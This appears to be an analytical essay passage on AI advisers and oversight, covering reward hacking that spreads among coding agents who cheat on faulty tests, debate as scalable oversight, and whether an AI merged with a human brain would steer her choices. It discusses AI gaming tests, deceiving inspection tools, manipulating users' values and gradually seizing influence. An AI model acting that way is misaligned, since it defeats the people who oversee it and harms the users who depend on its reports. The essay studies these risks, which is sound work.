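AI agents that work together can also pick up bad habits from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. In one experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat listed as accepted in a shared record.

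Rejecting cheats did little to stop agents who saw them from cheating too. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours and no work was marked as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

A principal who wants several independent answers should therefore keep the agents from seeing one another's work until each has finished. However, this also prevents honest agents from warning the rest. In Vaid's networks, cheating reached 30% after three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent and 12% when they posted warnings. Models also differ a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem, so it is unclear whether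 opinions spread in the same way.

An adviser can also undermine competition by controlling which rivals his client hears. Suppose he asks ten outside experts on her behalf what the right share is. All are honest and unbiased, and each makes an independent error, typically of 10 points. The average of their answers would usually be off by only about three points. But if he passes on only the highest answer, it will be about 15 points too high on average. She will be worse off than if he had picked an answer at random, even though she hears a sincere second opinion from an expert.

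An AI assistant that consults other models and summarises their answers has the same opportunity. The client can protect herself by choosing the experts, or at least by asking to see every answer. But she would then have to read ten answers, which is the work she wanted the assistant to do.

### Judging a dispute

When advisers disagree, someone who knows less than they do has to decide who is right. AI researchers study this problem through debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. They often compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. In the earlier experiments that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews, judges did worse under consultancy than under debate, and many of the human judges' mistakes arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. *Confirmation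 bias* (2025) cites a finding that more capable consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often.

The first two rows of the table give results from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), in which people judged claims about COVID-19. The other two rows come from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

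| Judge | What the judge heard | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| People | One consultant | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The drop in the last row could be due to chance (*p* = 0.068), but in most settings debate did not help the weaker AI judges the way it helped people. Debate may also be the wrong format for the judges who most need help. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of debating it. The weakest judges did 6.3% better this way, while stronger judges did about 3% worse. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four oversight games, including debate. In every game, the overseer succeeded less often as the system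 it oversaw grew stronger.

In these debates, the researchers assign the two sides, so one debater always defends the right answer. But two AI advisers who share a mistake would agree, and the client would have no dispute to judge.

Debate can also make a client worse off if her adviser is honest. Suppose he is right 90% of the time, a rival contests everything he says, and she picks the right side 70% of the time, about as often as the people in the COVID-19 experiment. She would be right more often if she accepted all his answers. She needs the rival only if she has reason to doubt the adviser's motives or competence, and a client who cannot judge the dispute may not be able to judge his motives or competence either.

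### Rival sources in government

In 1974, during a struggle with President Nixon over spending, the US Congress set up the Congressional Budget Office so that it would no longer depend on the White House for budget estimates. In 1994, the office estimated that President Clinton's health plan would add about $74 billion to the deficit over six years, but the administration had expected it to save nearly $60 billion. Congress never passed the plan, which also had many opponents.

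The office employs fewer than 300 people, so it costs little compared with the trillions of dollars the government spends. But it mainly estimates the cost of bills others have written, so it gives Congress better facts without adding many options. It also gets some of its data from the agencies whose programmes it assesses. And if every member of Congress relies on its estimate, they will all repeat its errors.

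Presidents can also arrange for their own advisers to disagree. The political scientist Alexander George proposed a system for this in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972). Advisers argue for different options in front of the president, while a neutral manager makes sure the weaker sides have enough staff and information to make their case. George thought the manager should not also be an advocate, for much the same reason that a client should not let her adviser choose his own rivals.

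This takes a lot of the president's time, which is scarcest in a crisis. It can also become a ritual. In 1965, George Ball, a senior State Department official, argued repeatedly against sending more troops to Vietnam. James Thomson, who had worked in the Johnson administration, wrote in 1968 that the White House came to treat Ball as its official devil's advocate. Ball could feel he had spoken up and the others could feel they had listened, but the escalation went ahead.

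### Looking for oneself

A principal can also gather information herself. Her own observations may be crude, but their errors are largely unrelated to those of her advisers. Suppose she has ten advisers who are each typically off by 10 points, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, so their average is typically off by 8. Her own independent estimate is typically off by 20 points. If she gives it a weight of about 14% and the advisers' average the rest, her typical error falls to 7.4 points. Adding more advisers of the same kind instead could not reduce it below 7.7.

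Her estimate is less effective against a bias that all the advisers share. At that weight, it would reduce a bias of five points only to 4.3. Forming the estimate also takes time, and she may rely too much on what she has seen herself. A minister who visits one hospital may remember a single angry patient better than a report on a million others.

A client who wants to check her adviser's claims must also get her information independently of the adviser. An adviser can choose which funds a client sees, just as a hospital's managers may choose which wards a minister sees. A client who looks up a fund's fees in the prospectus has an independent source, but if she asks her adviser's app to read the prospectus and tell her the fees, she is relying on her adviser again.

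## Whether an AI that supplies inputs and options would direct a merged human-AI system

A client who distrusts her adviser's app can put it down and read the prospectus herself. She would find this harder if the app were linked directly to her brain and supplied much of what came into her mind. Elon Musk has nevertheless proposed such a link as a way for people to keep some control over advanced AI.

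### The case for merging

Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to develop brain-computer interfaces, devices that let a brain and a computer exchange signals. Tim Urban explained the reasoning behind it a year later in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*. Musk pictures the mind as two layers, a limbic system that produces feelings such as hunger and fear, and a cortex that thinks and plans. An AI connected to the brain would be a "tertiary layer". On this view, a person whose AI solved a problem would feel that she had solved it herself, just as she feels that she is hungry, not that her limbic system is. A disagreement with the AI would feel like her own indecision.

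Musk's argument that merging with AI would be safer depends on the speed of communication. Someone typing with two thumbs conveys so little that a fast AI would mostly act without her. Musk thinks an AI is more likely to turn on people the more separate it is from them, but that with a fast enough link it would serve the cortex as the cortex serves the limbic system. He also wants everyone to be able to have such an AI, so that billions of human-AI pairs would decide the future together and none could easily dominate.

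Musk explained the comparison in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*). He said the cortex is much smarter than the limbic system but spends most of its effort trying to keep it happy. He suggested that a far smarter AI might do the same for people, who would provide a "source of will". Talking to a person would be "like talking to a tree" for an AI that communicates at terabits per second, because he estimated that a person averages less than one bit per second over a day.

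OpenAI made the case more recently in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), when it announced that it was backing a brain-interface laboratory co-founded by OpenAI's own chief executive, Sam Altman. The company argued that technology becomes more powerful and useful each time people gain a more direct way to express what they want, but it made no promise about safety.

Existing implants do much less than this. Silverman reports, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, that American regulators let Neuralink begin a larger trial in November 2026, after just over 30 people had taken part in its earlier work. The first of them, Noland Arbaugh, is paralysed from the neck down. According to Vance, in *The Merge*, the implant reads signals from Arbaugh's motor cortex and lets him move a cursor by thinking. It carries his intentions to the computer, but he still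 gets the computer's facts and options from the screen. Musk already counts phones and laptops as a tertiary layer, so a person could come to depend on an AI for most of her facts and options without surgery.

### Faster interaction and the limbic comparison

*Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, by the pseudonymous writer niplav, collects the arguments for and against merging as a way to make AI pursue human goals. One objection is that merging may only speed up interaction. A person can already type the same instructions and corrections that she could give an AI through an implant. Suppose she checks 10 of the 100 decisions her AI makes each day. An implant that doubled her speed would let her check 20, but once the AI made 200 decisions a day, she would again be checking one in ten. Urban raised a similar doubt with Musk, who answered that more bandwidth would not solve every problem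 but was "directionally correct".

niplav also calls the limbic comparison "leaky", because the two parts of the brain are not best seen as a smarter optimiser and a weaker one with different goals. They evolved together in one body, and the cortex learns what to pursue partly from the feelings that the limbic system produces. An AI gets its goals from a company's training process, so the loyalty of the cortex is weak evidence about what the AI would do.

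Musk's main example of this loyalty, sex, is not very reassuring. Sexual desire presumably evolved because it led to children, but people have used their intelligence to satisfy it without having children. An AI that tried to satisfy people's limbic systems might similarly find ways to make people feel they had succeeded when they had not.

The person may also slow the pair down. If her part of the work takes a tenth of the time, the pair can never become more than ten times faster, however fast the AI gets, unless she does less. A competitor without a human part would not have this limit. For this reason, niplav expects that AI systems without a human part might outcompete merged ones, and adds that an AI with different goals would have a motive to remove a partner who could interfere. Even so, the exercise left niplav with a somewhat better opinion of brain-interface research, though niplav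 still preferred other approaches.

### Four premises

We can set out the argument that the AI would be in charge like this:

1. What a person chooses depends on what she believes and which options she knows about.
2. In a merged system, the AI supplies nearly all of her beliefs and options.
3. She cannot check what it supplies.
4. The AI's goals differ from hers.

If all four premises held completely, outcomes would follow the AI's goals even though the human made every choice. In practice, each premise is likely to hold only to some degree.

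The first premise is hard to deny, but it leaves out the person's values. A prosecutor has to investigate more carefully to persuade a more demanding judge. In the same way, a person's values can limit what the AI can get her to do, even when it controls everything she hears.

Whether the second premise holds depends on the design. Someone with an implant like Arbaugh's still sees and remembers things for herself and can talk to other people. But OpenAI expects future interfaces to rely on AI that can "interpret intent" from "limited and noisy signals". The AI would then help make the choice as well as inform it, which an ordinary adviser could do only by acting in his client's name.

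Suppose the AI can estimate what a user wants from her brain signals, with a typical error of 10 points, or from her past behaviour, with a typical error of 5. If the errors are independent, the rule for weighting advice gives her past behaviour a weight of 0.8 and her signals a weight of 0.2. She would usually be pleased with the result, which would be closer to what she wanted than an estimate from her signals alone. But if she changed her mind, the AI's estimate would at first move only a fifth of the way towards what she now wanted.

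The third premise is true of only some questions. She can test a computer program by running it, even if she could not have written it. But she cannot easily test a prediction about which career will make her happiest in thirty years, and she will not notice a good option that the AI leaves out.

However, a person can doubt advice she cannot check. Crawford and Sobel's client allows for her adviser's bias, but she can do this only if she knows the advice came from someone else. If Musk is right that the AI's ideas would feel like her own, she would not think to discount them. People already lose track of which ideas came from a chatbot, and the more successful the merger, the less able she would be to discount the AI's ideas. This seems to me a more serious problem for the proposal than the limits on bandwidth.

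The fourth premise determines how much she loses. An AI with exactly her goals would steer her to what she would have chosen with the same knowledge. It would still have real authority, because changing its goals would change the outcomes, but she would lose nothing as long as its goals matched hers.

### A thousand plans

In the form of merging that niplav considers most straightforward, the AI presents possible outcomes, the person signals how much she likes each, and the AI pursues the ones she rates highest. The choice then depends heavily on who lists the options and who knows what they are worth.

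Suppose there are 1,000 possible plans, each with one score from 0 to 1 for the person and another for the AI. All scores in that range are equally likely, and the person's scores are unrelated to the AI's. The table shows the average score each party gets from the chosen plan.

| Arrangement | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| She knows all 1,000 plans and chooses alone | 0.999 | 0.50 |
| She chooses from the AI's top three | 0.75 | 0.998 |
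| The AI proposes plans, and she vetoes any that score below 0.9 for her | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| The same, but she relies on the AI to tell her the scores | 0.50 | 0.999 |

In the second row, the AI's top three plans are no better or worse for her than three drawn at random, and the best of three random scores averages 3/4. She loses out because the list is short, and would average 0.97 if she saw the AI's top thirty.

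With the veto in the third row, her goals narrow the choice to about 100 plans, and the AI gets its favourite among them. The AI does not need to know her scores, because it can propose plans in its own order of preference until she accepts one, which takes ten proposals on average.

She could hold out for more by vetoing everything below 0.99. She would then average 0.995 and the AI's average would fall to about 0.90, but she would have to judge about 100 proposals each time. Musk's bandwidth argument has some force here, since a person who could judge plans faster could set a higher standard. She would also need to know that such good plans existed. If she could think of only one plan herself, worth 0.5 on average, she might accept anything better than that, and would then average 0.75.

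In the last row, the AI says that its favourite plan is worth 0.95 to her, and she approves it. Disbelieving the AI would not help her much, because she still could not tell good plans from bad ones. She might eventually notice that the plans were turning out worse than promised, but only if she judged the results for herself. She would be partly protected if she could see half of a plan's value for herself and had to rely on the AI's report only for the other half. By holding the half she could see to her standard of 0.9, she would average 0.95 on that half and 0.5 on the other, or about 0.73 overall.

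She loses less when the two sets of scores are related. Suppose they are identical for some of the plans and unrelated for the rest:

| Plans with identical scores | Her average from the AI's top three | Her average from the AI's favourite, taken on trust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Half | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.996 | 0.90 |

With three plans to choose from, she needs only one that she and the AI agree about, provided that she can recognise it. If she takes the AI's favourite on trust, she depends on their agreeing about that particular plan. She would do better if they disagreed slightly about every plan. If a correlation of 0.8 came from many small differences, the AI's favourite would be worth nearly 0.99 to her.

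These figures also assume that the worst plan is worthless but harmless. If 1% of the plans would ruin her, with a score of −100, and the AI's scores were unrelated to hers, the plan it scored highest would be worth about −0.5 to her on average, which is worse than having no plan.

### What the person might still control

Everyone depends on inputs they did not choose, so dependence alone is not capture. A child does not pick her parents, her language or her schoolbooks, and we don't usually conclude that somebody else directs her life. But her parents, teachers and newspapers have different aims and make different mistakes, so she can compare them. If one AI supplied most of what she knew, she would have little to compare it with, like a client whose advisers all rely on the same source.

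Her values would still filter what the AI offered, as in the third row of the first table. In the fourth row, her values and standard are the same, but they filter nothing out because the AI supplies the scores.

A well-aligned AI would make the transfer of control harmless, but the protection would come from the alignment, and the merger would add little safety. niplav argues that merging with an AI that single-mindedly pursues a goal would help only if the AI were already aligned. Merging might help to align it, since brain signals could give it more information about what people value. But the same information would help a misaligned AI predict what the human would accept and which arguments would persuade them.

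The most promising objection is that closer coupling could let the person inspect the AI, following its reasoning as it happened and noticing if it tried to hide something. This would directly undermine the third premise. But niplav points out that an AI which understood both her and the inspection tool could alter itself so that the tool displayed something designed to influence her, such as signs that the AI was suffering in confinement. Speed is also a problem, because if the AI produced a thousand lines of reasoning for every line she could read, whatever chose the lines she saw would set her agenda.

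A link that could also write to her brain would be riskier than one that could only read from it. People have long experience of resisting manipulation through speech, but, as niplav notes, the brain probably has no comparable defences against signals sent directly to its neurons. *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* explores this risk with a language model in place of a person. A second system read and altered the model's internal activity. Alterations suited to the task improved the model's performance, but unsuitable ones reduced it by a larger amount. This is only weak evidence about what would happen to a person's control over her goals, because a language model is not a brain and the simulation measured performance on tasks.

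### When the person's values change

The example of the thousand plans holds her scores fixed, but an AI that supplied most of her inputs might change what she valued. Suppose her goals move 5% of the remaining distance towards the AI's each year. After twenty years, the gap will be 36% of its original size. She will be happier with the AI's advice even if the advice has not changed, so a developer who tracked users' satisfaction would see steady improvement.

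There is little direct evidence on whether an AI that supplies inputs and options would come to direct the merged system. In experiments, slanted autocomplete tools and altered survey answers have shifted people's opinions, but those experiments were short, and the study of conversations with Claude did not follow users over time. A shift of 5% a year would be very hard to detect in such studies.

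Urban worried that a hacker with access to a brain interface could change someone's thoughts or vote without that person knowing. The company that ran the interface, or the AI itself, would have at least as much access.

People also change their values for good reasons, and an AI that held a woman of fifty to what she wanted at twenty would serve her badly. The test for capture can help separate such changes from ones the AI directed, if we apply it to the values themselves. The AI directed the change if an AI with different goals would have led her to different values. If she would have reached the same values with either AI, her own experience and reasoning are a more likely explanation. We can't observe both outcomes for one person, but researchers could randomly assign assistants with different leanings to many people and compare their values years later.

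### Does agency theory predict large losses?

A person whose AI directed the merged system might still be better off than she would be alone. Economists have studied for half a century how much principals lose to their agents, and one of them, Robin Hanson, thinks the findings are evidence against the more alarming forecasts about AI.

Hanson was criticizing a scenario by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, which Overcoming Bias' *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* quotes at length. Christiano argues that machine learning is best at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. An AI can try to get Bob to vote for Alice by testing many messages and keeping the ones that work. It cannot use trial and error to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Christiano fears that powerful systems will therefore pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want. For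 example, advisers would manipulate investors into thinking they had made a difference. Influence-seeking systems could also spread until people could no longer take back control.

Hanson replies that agency rents and losses probably grow roughly in line with the value of the work, so people with more capable AI would lose more to it but also gain more from it. Agency models usually assume perfectly rational agents, who are in effect infinitely smart, yet these models imply only modest rents. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers and doubts that the child would do worse, on average, with more capable ones. Hanson argues that anyone who thinks AI is radically different has to explain why.

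The thousand plans partly support Hanson. However clever the AI is, a person who can judge its proposals accurately and refuse them never does worse than her fallback. But Overcoming Bias also lists factors that do make agency problems worse, including hidden information, agents who are hard to replace and agents who can easily coordinate. More capable AI could bring all of these, even if intelligence does no harm by itself. The gap between people and AI may also widen, whereas the young monarch will grow up and learn to judge ministers.

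Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson later examined the dispute and asked Christiano about it. Christiano did not think the scenario required unusually high rents, because AI systems could earn ordinary rents, save them and slowly gain influence. Suppose wealth grows by 5% a year, people own all of it at first, and AI systems collect 2% of people's wealth each year and save it. After 34 years, people would be more than two and a half times as rich as at the start but would own only about half of the total. Agency theory measures the 2% but does not predict what the AI systems would do with their half.

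Carlier and Davidson also considered an older scenario, associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI does something catastrophic that nobody had thought of. Nearly all agency models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, so they rule this scenario out, and the modest losses found in them are not evidence against it. Despite an extensive search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasoned less well than the agent. They doubted that economists would learn much by adding unawareness to the models, because the results would follow almost directly from the hidden actions the modeller assumed.

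Hanson answered that real principals are often unaware of what their agents can do. If models that ignored this had explained real agency problems badly, economists would have had good reason to add it. So either unawareness about AI differs greatly from the ordinary kind, or a model of it would be a useful contribution. Hanson added that simple models can be useful even when their conclusions follow quickly, as with supply and demand. In reply, one of the pair agreed that the catastrophic scenario involves far more unawareness than usual, and that this counts somewhat against it, but said that a sudden, very large gap in intelligence could produce it.

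Auster and Pavoni's work on hidden options suggests that Hanson is right about the value of such models. When the manager hid some of the machines from the company, the company's expected loss rose by only about a tenth, a result that is hard to guess from the assumptions. But none of those machines could have destroyed the company. If a few of the options were ruinous, the loss could be enormous, and we cannot learn from agency theory whether a real AI would have such options.

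Hanson's reassurance also depends on the principal being able to refuse. Carlier and Davidson expected people to stop using AI systems that they could not hold to their agreements. A client can dismiss an adviser, though she may find it hard after twenty years of relying on him. Someone who had merged with an AI would have to give up what felt like part of her own mind, and she might have to use that part to make the decision.
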